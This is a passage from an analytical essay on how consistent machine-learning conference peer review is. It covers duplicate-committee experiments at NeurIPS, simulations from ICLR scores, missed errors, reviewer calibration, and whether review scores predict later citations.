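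The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews and at 0.586 after the authors had replied and the reviewers had finished their discussions. Several weeks of replies and discussion therefore barely changed how closely the committees agreed. NeurIPS had 17 times as many papers as ESA, so its result is the better evidence about large conferences. It also supports the suspicion from 2014 that discussion mostly brings members of the same committee into agreement with each other.

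As in 2014, noise in the reviewers' scores can explain nearly all of the flip rate. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, simulated the model of quality plus noise, using the 2014 correlation between committees. When they accepted the top 24.5% of papers twice, with new reviewers each time, the two lists overlapped by 50.5%. That is very close to the overlap in both NeurIPS experiments, though they had not fitted the model to match it.

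Their model also estimates a paper's chance of acceptance when papers are ranked by the judgment that all reviewers share, whether or not that judgment is right. A paper between the top 3% and the top 10% gets in 74% of the time, one between the top 10% and the top 25% gets in 51% of the time, and one in the bottom half gets in 5% of the time. The bottom half still supplies about a tenth of accepted papers because it contains so many.

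### Making the conference more selective

NeurIPS accepts most papers as posters and promotes a few to spotlights or oral presentations. Area chairs in 2021 also noted which posters they wouldn't mind rejecting and which rejected papers they wouldn't mind accepting. Beygelzimer and colleagues could therefore work out how much the committees would have disagreed if the conference had been more or less selective:

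| Papers counted as accepted | Acceptance rate | Disagreement rate | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only orals and spotlights | 3.1% | 5.4% | 89% | 0.08 |
| Accepted papers, minus the posters that area chairs would let go | 16.0% | 20.3% | 63% | 0.25 |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 23.0% | 51% | 0.35 |
| Accepted papers, plus the rejects that area chairs would let in | 34.4% | 29.4% | 43% | 0.35 |

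(Beygelzimer and colleagues print 5.8% as the disagreement rate for orals and spotlights. One committee chose 29 such papers and the other chose 25, with 3 in common, so they disagreed on 48 of the 882, or 5.4%. The 5.8% matches the 51 papers on either list, including the 3 on both. The same slip would explain why the chairs' first report gave the gain over chance as 3%, which the later paper corrected to 8%.)

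The committees agreed on the top papers only a little more than a lottery would have. Two random lists of this size would share about one paper, and would share three or more about one time in twenty. More than half of the spotlights that either committee chose were rejected by the other. The six papers chosen as orals did a little better, since the other committee accepted all six, but only as posters.

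Noise would produce some of this decline, but it seems steeper than reviewers' scores alone would make it. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate from the 2021 plots that about a quarter of the picks would have matched if the committees had chosen the same number of papers by average score. The actual match was 11%. Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that chairs choosing papers for talks also consider things like interest to a broad audience, which may be more subjective than a score. The numbers are too small to be sure, because lists this short would share three papers or fewer about 7% of the time even if the true overlap were a quarter.

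The committees also agreed little on another rare choice, which papers to flag for an extra ethics review. One flagged 23 and the other 22, with only 3 in common.

Beygelzimer and colleagues draw two lessons for future chairs: making the conference much more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary, and making it less selective wouldn't help much. The second seems to contradict Bast, who recommended accepting more papers to reduce randomness, because they use different measures. Raising the acceptance rate from 22.7% to 34.4% cuts the flip rate from 51% to 43%, which benefits authors. But a lottery's flip rate would also fall, from 77% to 66%, so the committees do no better relative to chance, and kappa stays at 0.35.

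The two middle thresholds also depend on notes that area chairs did not always keep up to date. When the chairs moved papers up or down late in the process, some area chairs changed the verdict but not the note, which left nine duplicated papers marked as rejects that could be bumped down.

### Why the committees split

Many of the 203 splits were close calls. In about 62 of them, one committee rejected the paper, the other accepted it as a poster, and at least one of the two wouldn't have minded the opposite decision. If these splits don't count as disagreements, the disagreement rate falls from 23.0% to 16.0%. The lower rate shouldn't be compared with the 35.1% baseline, because two committees deciding at random would also agree more often if near misses counted as agreement, and Beygelzimer and colleagues don't say by how much.

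At the other extreme, there were 24 papers on which the two committees reached opposite verdicts, each unanimously. Their authors could not have told from either set of reviews that the decision could have gone the other way.

After the conference announced its decisions, the chairs showed the area chairs and senior area chairs of the split papers the other committee's reviews and asked what they now thought. The chairs received answers about 99 of the papers, but from both committees for only 18. In 48% of the answers, the respondent called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement, which one area chair described as "noise on the decision frontier". In 45%, the respondent stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7%, they thought the other committee had been right.

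The two committees disagreed on every split paper, so impartial respondents would have preferred the other committee's decision about as often as their own. The actual respondents preferred their own more than six times as often. Beygelzimer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: people find it hard to change their minds, different borderline papers appeal to different people, and the chairs who responded may have been more diligent and so made better decisions. The last reason could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

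In written comments, respondents attributed some splits to one committee finding a problem that the other had missed, such as an error in a proof or very similar earlier work. Four papers that one committee had accepted, including a spotlight, were rejected because of a flaw the chairs considered fatal. In two more cases the committees couldn't agree on whether the flaw was fatal, and the conference eventually accepted both papers. Cortes and Lawrence found no fatal flaws among their 43 split papers in 2014, but at the 2021 rate of four in 203, they would have expected only about one.

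The authors' replies may have added some disagreement. The chairs had asked authors to reply to both sets of reviews, but some told the chairs that they would only write a detailed reply for the copy with the better scores. For 50 papers, the authors commented on the better copy and ignored the other. The conference accepted only two of the 50, so complete neglect can explain at most two of the 203 splits. This count excludes hasty replies to the worse copy, which would tend to widen the gap between the copies and make the committees look less consistent than they were. The committees also accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, against 25.8% for the rest of the conference, which Beygelzimer and colleagues think may be due to the authors' behaviour.

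### Whether review has become noisier

Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that review had become noisier between 2014 and 2021. The 2014 experiment had only 166 papers, so its kappa of 0.33 has a margin of error of about 0.17. The comparison can therefore rule out a dramatic decline in consistency, but not a moderate one.

Submissions to NeurIPS have more than tripled since 2021, to 30,709 in 2026, and no conference appears to have run another duplicate-committee experiment in that time. Huang, writing in October 2026, calls the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements. This overlooks the ESA experiment, but Huang mentions none after 2021.

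People who run large conferences think that size adds noise. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives several reasons. The conference had to recruit more first-time area chairs, and new topics grew faster than the supply of people qualified to judge them. To guard against collusion among reviewers, the chairs relied less on reviewers' own requests for papers and more on automatic matching. They also noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or were critical when talking privately to the area chair. All of these could plausibly make review worse, but the chairs did not measure their effects.

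Review could also seem to be getting worse even if committees disagree at the same rate as before, because growth in submissions means many more people have had an unlucky rejection. In 2014, about 13% of submissions, or roughly 200 papers, would have been rejected by the conference's committee and accepted by another. If the 2021 rate still held in 2025, when NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions, the number would be about 2,500.

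### An estimate from public scores

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) publishes its reviews, including those of rejected papers. Huang used 134,912 of them, covering 36,113 papers from 2017 to 2025, to estimate what a second committee would have decided. The work is a preprint by one independent researcher, who registered the analysis plan only after starting to fit the models.

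Huang first fits the model of quality plus noise to each year's scores, allowing for changes in the rating scale. Single-reviewer reliability ranged from 0.38 to 0.58 across years. Huang then fits a rule that predicts ICLR's decisions from the average and spread of each paper's scores. A simulation draws two new sets of scores for every paper, applies the rule to each set, and counts how often the two decisions differ. With ICLR's typical number of reviewers each year, the decisions differed on 20% to 25% of papers.

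This is a refined version of the shortcut that Price recommended after the 2014 experiment, which would have overstated that year's consistency. Huang's version has the same problem. The real test was whether the model for ICLR 2021 could reproduce the result of NeurIPS 2021, where the committees disagreed on 26.6% of the 764 papers that authors did not withdraw:

| | Disagreement rate | Correlation of average scores |
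|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 committees | 26.6% | 0.59 |
| Simulated committees of three | 24.0% | 0.60 |
| Simulated committees of four | 21.9% | 0.67 |

The simulation with three reviewers is within the margin of error. The simulation with four is too consistent (p ≈ 0.008). Four is probably the right number, because it is the most common number of reviews in a public collection of NeurIPS 2021 papers, though that collection consists mostly of accepted papers.

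Huang discusses two likely reasons for the failure. The first is that the public scores are the final ones, recorded after reviewers' scores had converged during discussion, which is likely the problem with the 2014 score model too. The second is that the model assumes area chairs apply a fixed rule, when they probably add some randomness. If the simulated area chairs instead accept each paper at random with its predicted probability of acceptance, disagreement with four reviewers rises to 25.7%, which fits the experiment. However, treating everything the rule can't predict as chance is an extreme assumption, and the data can't show which explanation is right.

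The test also can't detect a model whose reviewers agree too little, only one whose reviewers agree too much. When Huang set the reliability to 0.7, the simulated committees disagreed on only 11.5% of papers, which the NeurIPS result clearly rules out. At a reliability of 0.2, about half the fitted value, they disagreed on 25.6%, which passes the test.

Huang mainly examines whether decisions at ICLR became less stable as submissions grew 24-fold. For committees of two reviewers, disagreement rose by a statistically significant 0.62 percentage points a year (p = 0.017). But this calculation excludes withdrawn papers, whose share grew from zero in the 2017 data to a quarter in 2025. Most withdrawn papers had low scores, and two committees would usually agree to reject them. With these papers included, the rise is only 0.21 points a year and could easily be due to chance.

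ICLR also moved from three reviewers per paper to four in 2021, which made its decisions more stable and roughly cancelled out any rise in noise. Reliability showed no significant trend. Huang's conclusion that there is no robust trend is fair, but with nine yearly data points the analysis could reliably detect only a rise of at least about 0.6 or 0.7 points a year, or around five points over the whole period. The estimator was also off by nearly five points in the one year that allowed a check. If reviewers now influence each other more during discussion, the estimator's error would have grown over time and could hide a real increase in noise.

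### Review quality and the ICLR 2026 leak

Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, looked at the text of reviews instead of the scores. They took about 1,000 reviews from each year of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language technology. They measured how much each review contained, how many usable suggestions it made, and how closely it referred to the paper, then combined these into one quality score. The combined score correlated at 0.5 to 0.8 with ratings by human judges. The median showed no consistent decline, and neither did the worst 10% of reviews. (The lowest-scoring review of all, from ICLR 2019, rated the paper just above the line and promised to add the text the next day, which the reviewer never did.)

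These results are some evidence against the idea that reviewers have become lazier, but they don't measure agreement, since two detailed reviews can recommend opposite decisions. The public NeurIPS data is also limited, because it goes back only to 2021 and includes reviews of rejected papers only if their authors agree.

Writing help from AI may also raise scores on these measures. The score rose slightly at ICLR and NeurIPS in 2025, and longer reviews score higher. In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine learning conference, reviewers who could use language models in limited ways wrote reviews 5.5% to 7% longer than reviewers who could not. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores or decisions.

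ICLR 2026 became an accidental experiment when someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview during the discussion period and published the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of the submissions. Reports of collusion, threats and harassment followed. The programme chairs reset every score to its value before the authors' replies, froze the discussion, and gave each paper a new area chair, who had to judge how the discussion would have ended. The programme chairs found that the relationship between scores and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years and took this as a sign that the approach had worked.

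It's a weak sign, because area chairs who mostly follow the scores would produce the same pattern whichever papers they accepted. It doesn't show that the original area chairs would have chosen the same papers. ICLR accepted or rejected 13,763 papers. If the original area chairs had also judged even a few hundred of them, ICLR could have directly measured how much decisions depend on the area chair, although both area chairs for each paper would have worked from the same reviews.

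Many of those decisions may well have been fragile. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as a conference that accepts the papers with the highest average scores. Under that model, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer moved their rating by a single step, which was two points on that year's ten-point scale. Most papers scored close to the acceptance threshold.

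### The cost of another experiment

A new duplicate-committee experiment would add proportionally less work for a large conference than the last one did, because its precision depends on the number of papers duplicated rather than their share of submissions. In 2021, duplicating 10% of submissions added about 10% to the programme committee's work. Duplicating 882 papers in 2026 would have added less than 3%. Such an experiment could detect a change of eight or nine percentage points in the flip rate from 2021. Bast similarly argued that the extra work is negligible if one large conference takes it on from time to time.

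NeurIPS chose a different experiment for 2026. It assigns each participating reviewer, separately for each paper, to work alone, to use a language model with little guidance, or to use one in a more structured way.

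## Where the disagreement comes from

In both NeurIPS experiments, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. These counts don't identify the cause. Reviewers might overlook errors, weigh the same strengths differently, use the scoring scale differently, disagree about what good research is, or sway one another in discussion. Each cause would need a different remedy.

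Some of these causes can also make review worse without making it inconsistent. If every reviewer misses the same error, for example, that error won't make the two committees disagree, so a consistency experiment won't detect it.

### Errors that reviewers miss

Experimenters can measure how much reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper and counting how many the reviewers report. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight errors into one paper, and none of the established reviewers who read it found more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. In a larger test with reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*, experimenters took three reports of randomised trials, removed the authors' names and added nine major errors to each, as *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes. Between 418 and 522 reviewers read each report and found an average of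 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*.

At a major machine learning conference, only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw that experimenters had inserted. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, by Kim, Deng and colleagues, takes this result from a survey of peer review research by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. How often reviewers miss a planted flaw depends on how hard the experimenters made it to find, so this isn't a general rate for missed errors.

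Missed errors cause splits only when some committees find them and others don't. Suppose a committee rejects a paper if any member notices a certain flaw, and accepts it otherwise. If reviewers notice the flaw independently, at the *BMJ* rate (2.6 out of nine, or 29%) or the conference rate (1 in 79, or 1.3%), the results are:

| Chance that one reviewer notices | Reviewers per committee | Chance that a committee notices | Chance that two committees split |
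|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 3 | 64% | 46% |
| 29% | 10 | 97% | 6% |
| 1.3% | 3 | 4% | 7% |
| 1.3% | 10 | 12% | 21% |

Adding reviewers nearly eliminates disagreement between committees over the easier flaw but triples it over the harder one. Committees of three almost always miss the harder flaw and so agree to accept the paper, whereas larger committees sometimes catch it.

In both 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS chairs looked at papers on which the two committees had disagreed and found almost none with a fatal flaw that only one committee had noticed. Reviewers also seem to use the term "fatal flaw" loosely. Shah, Tabibian and colleagues (2017), in *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process*, report that at least one reviewer flagged a fatal flaw in 32% of submissions. When the conference later asked reviewers to rank the papers they had read, 176 of them put a paper they had flagged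 above one they hadn't.

Researchers have tested several ways to check for errors more carefully, but training reviewers has not clearly helped. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of workshops, self-teaching, mentoring and feedback from editors, with 616 reviewers in total, and found no effect on review quality. The trials' results varied a lot, so a modest benefit is still possible.

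Giving reviewers a narrower job has worked better. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and an online checklist judged the reports of about 120 randomised trials and detected inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process had. The usual process is a weak comparison, since *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of trials. The junior researchers were also checking whether methods were adequately described, which is easier to verify than whether the methods were sound.

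AI systems may suit this kind of checking, but what they catch depends on where someone tells them to look. Shah said in a talk reported by The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2025) that GPT-4 caught the most obvious planted flaws on every run but found a subtler one only after he reworded the prompt to point to that part of the manuscript. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. Litvak had made the seven errors that every system missed by deleting information. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which could create new disagreements about sound papers. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is already deploying an AI reviewer to assess soundness, but no duplicate-committee experiment has tested whether error checks make decisions more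 consistent.

### Different weights for the same criteria

Two reviewers can agree on a paper's strengths and weaknesses and still recommend different decisions because they weight the criteria differently. For example, both might give it 4 out of 5 for technical quality and 2 for novelty. If one gives quality 70% of the weight and novelty 30%, the overall score is 3.4, and if the other does the reverse, it is 2.6. If the threshold for acceptance is 3, the first would recommend accepting the paper and the second would recommend rejecting it.

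As a remedy, Ritesh Noothigattu, Shah and Ariel Procaccia proposed in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2021) replacing each reviewer's private weighting with one that represents the whole community. Their method uses all of a conference's reviews to find the single function that most closely reproduces the overall scores from the criterion scores, on the condition that a better criterion score never lowers the result. The conference then applies this function to each reviewer's criterion scores and uses the output in place of the reviewer's overall score. If the function in the example weighted quality and novelty equally, both reviewers' scores would become 3.0.

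To define "closest", the three researchers considered a family of measures with two settings. The first, *p*, controls how to combine the errors on one reviewer's papers, and the second, *q*, controls how to combine the totals across reviewers. Higher settings give large errors more influence. Nobody knows the correct overall scores, so the researchers couldn't choose the settings by accuracy. Instead, they listed three properties that a reasonable method should have and proved that only *p* = *q* = 1, which minimises the sum of absolute differences, has all of them. One of the properties is that reviewers can't pull the function towards their own views by misreporting their overall scores.

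The philosopher Carole Lee had described a related problem in *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review* (2015). Lee argued that commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into one number, introduces bias when reviewers systematically favour some criteria over others in ways that don't serve science. A community function can't correct this, because it learns from the same reviewers. If they all gave too much weight to novelty and too little to rigour, the function would too.

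Evidence from NIPS 2016 suggests that differences in how reviewers weight criteria explain only a small part of their disagreement. The chairs replaced the single overall score with four, for technical quality, novelty, impact and clarity, and later collected rankings from 2,189 reviewers. The median of a reviewer's four scores matched the reviewer's own ranking of two papers about 90% of the time. A median gives no criterion extra weight, so most reviewers' rankings didn't depend on unusual weights. Weights may matter more when scores are tied, and on any one criterion reviewers gave the same score to over 30% of the pairs they compared. Reviewers may also have formed an overall impression first and then chosen four scores to match. In 55 cases, a reviewer scored one paper higher than another on all four criteria but ranked it lower, which no weighting can explain.

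The 2016 conference was also an uncontrolled test of separate scores for each criterion. Shah and colleagues ranked papers by average score and looked for the widest band in which two reviewers of the same two papers agreed on the better one at most 51% of the time. The band covered 45% of papers in 2015, when reviewers gave a single score, and 30% in 2016. But the chairs had also changed how they recruited reviewers and made decisions. The improvement may not be real, because the method accepts bands with as few as 100 comparisons, where the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Noothigattu and his co-authors applied their function to reviews from IJCAI 2017, a large AI conference, but that could not show whether a second committee would agree more often.

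### Different uses of the scale

Reviewers don't always use a scale as the organisers intend. In 2016, the chairs asked reviewers to give a 3 or higher only to papers in the top 30%, but nearly 60% of scores were that high. On each criterion, reviewers gave 10% to 16% of papers a 4 or 5, scores meant for the top 3%. This inflation causes disagreement, and hurts authors, only when some reviewers are more generous than others.

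The remedy for this is calibration, which NeurIPS tested in 2014. Correcting the scores for each reviewer's offset barely changed how well the two committees agreed, partly because offsets were only a small part of the variance in scores, and partly because most reviewers scored too few papers for the chairs to estimate their offsets well. With that year's variances, four scores per reviewer would recover only about 43% of the variation in offsets, even if the chairs had known the true quality of every paper.

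A conference could instead ask reviewers to rank their papers, since a reviewer's harshness doesn't affect the ranking. Shah and colleagues found that reviewers' rankings agreed with each other about as well as their scores did. They compared scores by checking whether two reviewers put the same two papers in the same order, which already removes any difference in harshness, so the result doesn't show whether harshness matters. It does show that rankings can break ties without adding noise.

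Whole research areas might also use the scale differently. In the 2015 conference, 50 of the 78 reviewers who specialised in reinforcement learning belonged to a cluster that shared few papers with other reviewers, so there was little to keep their standards in line with everyone else's. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, looked for such differences in 50,289 ICLR papers from 2021 to 2026. Among papers with an average score of about 5, ICLR accepted 52.6% in the five most successful topics and 6.6% in the five least successful.

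Those figures exaggerate the differences between topics. They compare the extremes of 55 topics, each with perhaps 80 papers at that score, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 19 points between the top five and the bottom five. They also combine six years, during which the score needed for acceptance fell. For 2026 alone, the median gap between two topics was 6.2 points, and the gap between the topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 15.3 points. Chance would produce gaps of about 5.7 and 15.3 points if each topic had 70 papers at that score and the conference accepted half of them.

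The main statistical test, which measures whether topic helps predict acceptance once the model includes score and year, also suggests a small effect. The test statistic was 341, compared with an average of 277 if topic labels were useless. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.005), but topic adds little predictive information beyond the score. Shah and colleagues found no significant difference between areas in 2016, with a sample about a twentieth of the size.

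Xu and colleagues accept that standards may legitimately differ between areas. They object that conferences treat the score as one common scale without recording how area chairs adjust it, and they want conferences to publish acceptance rates by area and score. Better matching of reviewers might also help. They cite the language technology conference ACL 2023, whose chairs matched reviewers to types of contribution. An earlier disadvantage for unconventional contributions then disappeared, though this was a comparison between years, not a randomised test.

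Differences between areas probably explain few of the splits in the NeurIPS experiments, because both committees for a paper drew on reviewers from its area. If reviewers in that area are unusually strict, both committees are strict.

### Papers with no single order

Even careful reviewers with the same information might disagree because they value different things in research. Some of the best evidence for this comes from a survey of NeurIPS 2021 authors by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, which asked people who had submitted more than one paper to rank their papers by scientific contribution. Two co-authors ranking the same pair of papers disagreed about a third of the time. Authors' rankings conflicted with the conference's decisions at about the same rate.

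Co-authors know their papers far better than reviewers do, so haste or missing expertise is unlikely to explain their disagreement. If they had ranked papers at random, they would have disagreed on half of the pairs. Under the model of quality plus noise, their disagreement on a third of pairs corresponds to a single-reviewer reliability of 0.5. Estimates for NeurIPS 2021 reviewers are between 0.26 and 0.32, at which they would disagree on about 40% of pairs. By this comparison, much of the disagreement between reviewers would remain even if they knew the papers as well as the authors do.

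The comparison is rough. One person's papers are probably more alike in quality than a random sample of submissions, which makes them harder to rank. On the other hand, co-authors have talked about the work for months and may have come to share each other's opinions. They may also favour the paper they did the most work on. Asking the same authors again later would help separate differences in taste, which should persist, from careless answers.

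Calibration can't help if reviewers value different things. More reviewers would make the average score more stable, and scoring each criterion separately would at least let a conference decide openly what to prioritise. Some conferences have tried using authors' opinions of their own papers. The "Isotonic Mechanism" adjusts reviewers' scores to fit the order in which an author ranks their own submissions. Xu and colleagues report that it reduced score errors in an experiment at ICML 2023, and that ICML adopted it in 2026. If co-authors disagree on which paper is better in a third of pairs, the adjusted scores depend on which author supplies the ranking.

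### Reviewers who influence one another

Reviewers give more similar scores after they see each other's reviews. Huang summarises two studies of this. Gao and colleagues found that a reviewer's final score at a language technology conference depended largely on their initial score and its distance from the other reviewers' scores. Kargaran and colleagues found that disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by about 9% to 10% after authors replied, mainly on high-quality papers.

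Neither finding proves that reviewers conform for the sake of agreement, because reviewers should lower their scores when another reviewer explains why a proof fails. Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues tested one form of undue influence in a randomised trial at ICML 2020. They asked either the most positive or the most negative reviewer of each paper to start the discussion, and found no evidence that papers with a positive opener were accepted more often. The trial doesn't rule out other kinds of influence, such as a gradual drift towards the average.

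Discussion may also change less than conference organisers expect. Of the 12,154 reviews that NIPS 2016 received before authors replied, only 1,193 had their scores changed later, and no reviewer took part in the discussion of 842 papers. In the 2014 experiment, reviewers on the same committee agreed more closely than the agreement between committees would suggest. Discussion could explain that whole gap only if about a quarter of reviewers had changed their scores by a full point on the ten-point scale. If reviewers were as reluctant to change their scores in 2014 as in 2016, shared tastes within each committee probably explain some of the gap. However, the 2016 scale had only five points, so small changes of mind may not have shown up.

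If conformity is a problem, the remedy is to base decisions on independent scores. NeurIPS 2021 provides an indirect test of this. The two committees' scores correlated almost as well before discussion as after it, so ignoring the changes reviewers made during discussion would have reduced consistency very little. Funders' comparisons of separate panels show the same pattern. Discussion can still be worth keeping, since it lets a reviewer who has found a serious error tell the others.

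### Whether to reduce the variation

Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia see differences between reviewers as a threat to unusual work. In their example, a few reviewers reject a highly novel paper because they care more about extensive experiments, although the community as a whole would have welcomed it. On this view, a more consistent process would save such papers.

The opposing argument is that consistency could shut out unusual work completely. If every committee had the same tastes, a paper that didn't suit them would be rejected everywhere. With some variation, a paper that appeals to one committee in five has a 59% chance of being accepted within four attempts.

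These arguments apply to different papers. Averaging more opinions protects a paper that most researchers in its field would like from an unlucky draw of reviewers, but it makes rejection more certain for a paper that only a minority would like. I don't think the experiments so far show which kind of unusual paper is more common, because they record verdicts and not how the wider field would have voted.

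A drawback of variation is that it gives weak papers a second chance as well as unusual ones. In Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation, a paper in the bottom half had a 5% chance of acceptance, which becomes 19% after four attempts, and reviewers have to read the paper each time. The argument for variation is weaker for grants, because an applicant may have only one or two suitable funders to try.

The case for keeping variation is reasonable for differences in taste and in how reviewers weigh criteria, but no author benefits from drawing a harsh scorer or a reviewer who has misread a proof. The reviewer offset is the easiest part of the variation to isolate, but also the smallest. The much larger subjective component mixes taste with mistakes, and nobody has yet separated them.

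A conference that wants to protect unusual papers could also change how it combines reviewers' opinions. Area chairs at ICLR seem to decide mostly by the average score. In Huang's model of their decisions, an extra point of spread between reviewers' scores hurts a paper only as much as a 0.04-point drop in its average. A paper that one reviewer loves and two dislike is therefore rejected mainly because its average is low.

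An alternative is to let a few people champion papers. NIPS 2016 chose its talks this way. Each pair of area chairs nominated one or two accepted papers, and the programme chairs chose among these, aiming for diversity and new ideas. A conference could reserve some of its ordinary acceptances for championed papers. This would probably raise the flip rate, because a second committee would have different champions, so organisers would need another way to judge whether it had worked.

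## Whether review scores predict later influence

To judge whether a change to peer review helps a conference choose better papers, organisers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from reviewers. Agreement between committees isn't a measure of quality, because committees that share a bias can agree on the wrong papers. Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS experiment, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked what had happened to the papers.

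### Citations, later publication and patents

Citations are the most common outside measure of a paper's influence because they are easy to count and come from the whole field. But they don't capture a paper's use in industry or public policy, and authors can gain them in ways that have little to do with merit. *Twin Papers* (2022) compared matched pairs of papers and found that longer papers, longer reference lists and self-citation were associated with more citations. Papers in the journal *IEEE Transactions on Signal Processing* received more citations than matched papers at a conference in the same field. Papers on crowded topics also get more citations. Because a few papers receive a large share of all citations, results can depend on whether an analyst compares averages, logarithms or ranks.

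Later publication is a weaker check because it depends on another committee, whose decisions are as noisy as the first committee's and may reflect the same tastes. Cortes and Lawrence searched for the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 and found 680. Other venues had published 427 of these, 177 were only on the preprint server arXiv, and 76 were elsewhere online. The most common new venue was the AI conference AAAI, with 72 papers, partly because its deadline came six days after NeurIPS sent out its decisions.

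Patents come closer to measuring practical use. Most research grants never lead directly to a patent, so analysts also count patents that cite the papers a grant produced. Patents can take many years to appear, which makes recent work look less useful than it is.

None of these measures can show whether a paper's claims are true. A paper with a mistake can collect hundreds of citations before anyone finds the mistake, and papers that point it out add to the count.

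### The 2014 papers seven years later

Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for all 414 papers at the 2014 conference and the 680 rejected papers they had traced. They took the logarithm of each count, so that a few highly cited papers wouldn't dominate, and correlated it with the reviewers' average scores.

| Papers | Reviewers' answer | Correlation with citations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
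| 414 accepted | Quality | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Impact | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 414 accepted | Confidence | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 680 rejected | Quality | 0.22 | 0.04 |

The quality score, which was the main basis for the decisions, had no detectable relationship with citations among accepted papers and a weak one among rejected papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that review was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

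However, reviewers who judged all papers equally well would produce a similar pattern. Nearly all accepted papers have high scores, and this narrow range weakens the correlation with citations, just as it lowers measured reliability (an effect called range restriction). Suppose scores and log citations both follow a normal curve, and the conference accepts the 414 highest-scoring of 1,678 papers. The standard deviation of scores is then about half that of all submissions among accepted papers, and about three quarters among rejected papers. A correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers would correspond to 0.29 across all submissions and 0.15 among accepted papers.

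The observed correlation for accepted papers was 0.05, which is lower than 0.15, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). So the data are compatible with reviewers being worse at judging strong papers, and also with range restriction alone. The 584 rejected papers that nobody could trace add to the uncertainty. If most were weak papers that their authors abandoned, counting them as uncited would have raised the correlation among rejected papers.

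Range restriction also makes the comparison between the three questions unfair. The conference chose papers largely by quality score, which narrowed the range of quality scores among accepted papers. It did not choose them by reviewers' confidence, so confidence scores kept most of their range. Confidence may predict future citations better than quality does, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.05 isn't enough to show that.

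Noise in the scores limits the correlation too. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.55 in 2014. Even if citations perfectly measured the quality that reviewers agree on, scores would correlate with citations at 0.74 across all submissions and 0.48 among accepted papers. The observed correlations of 0.29 and 0.15 are low compared with those ceilings, but not negligible. With a correlation of 0.29, a conference that accepts a quarter of its submissions would accept about 43% of the papers that end up in the most-cited tenth, while a lottery would accept 25% of them.

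Even so, more than half of the most-cited papers were rejected. In 2014, the most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

### Whether acceptance itself brings citations

Papers accepted at a prominent conference get talks, posters and a place in the proceedings, which could bring them citations regardless of merit. If so, scores would correlate with citations across all submissions partly because high scores lead to acceptance.

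Tran, Valtchanov and colleagues (2020), in *An Open Review of OpenReview*, measured the rank correlation between average review score and citation rate for papers submitted to ICLR 2020. It was 0.46 across all submissions, but only 0.17 among accepted posters and 0.22 among rejected or withdrawn papers. It was about zero for the 107 spotlights and 48 orals, although samples that small can't rule out a modest correlation. Tran and colleagues attributed most of the 0.46 to the exposure that comes with acceptance, because citation rates differed sharply between accepted and rejected papers.

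Tran and colleagues did not allow for range restriction, which would lower the correlations within each group anyway because each covers a narrower range of scores. If ICLR accepted the top 27% by score and citations did not jump at the acceptance line, an overall correlation of 0.46 would become about 0.35 among rejected papers and 0.13 among posters. They found a similar correlation for posters, but only 0.22 for rejected papers. A smooth relationship that gave 0.22 among rejected papers would give only about 0.30 overall. So roughly a third of the overall correlation seems to come from a jump in citations at the acceptance line, and the rest doesn't depend on acceptance.

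Exposure may not explain the whole jump. Area chairs read the reviews and discussions as well as the scores, and may have picked the better papers from those with similar scores. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) describes the same difficulty when comparing conferences. Papers at more selective conferences get more citations, perhaps because reviewers choose well, because authors send their weaker papers elsewhere, or because a prestigious venue makes a paper more visible. A conference that accepted some borderline papers at random, as Bast suggested after the ESA experiment, could measure the effect of acceptance directly by comparing those papers with the ones rejected in the same draw.

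A larger sample of accepted papers gives a better estimate of how well review scores predict influence within that group. Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research*, correlated average scores with log citations per month for 15,002 accepted papers on OpenReview and found an overall correlation of 0.19.

| Accepted papers | Number | Correlation of score with citations |
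|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 414 | 0.05 |
| NeurIPS 2021 to 2023 | 7,801 | 0.09 to 0.10 each year |
| ICLR 2018 to 2023 | 4,920 | 0.15 |

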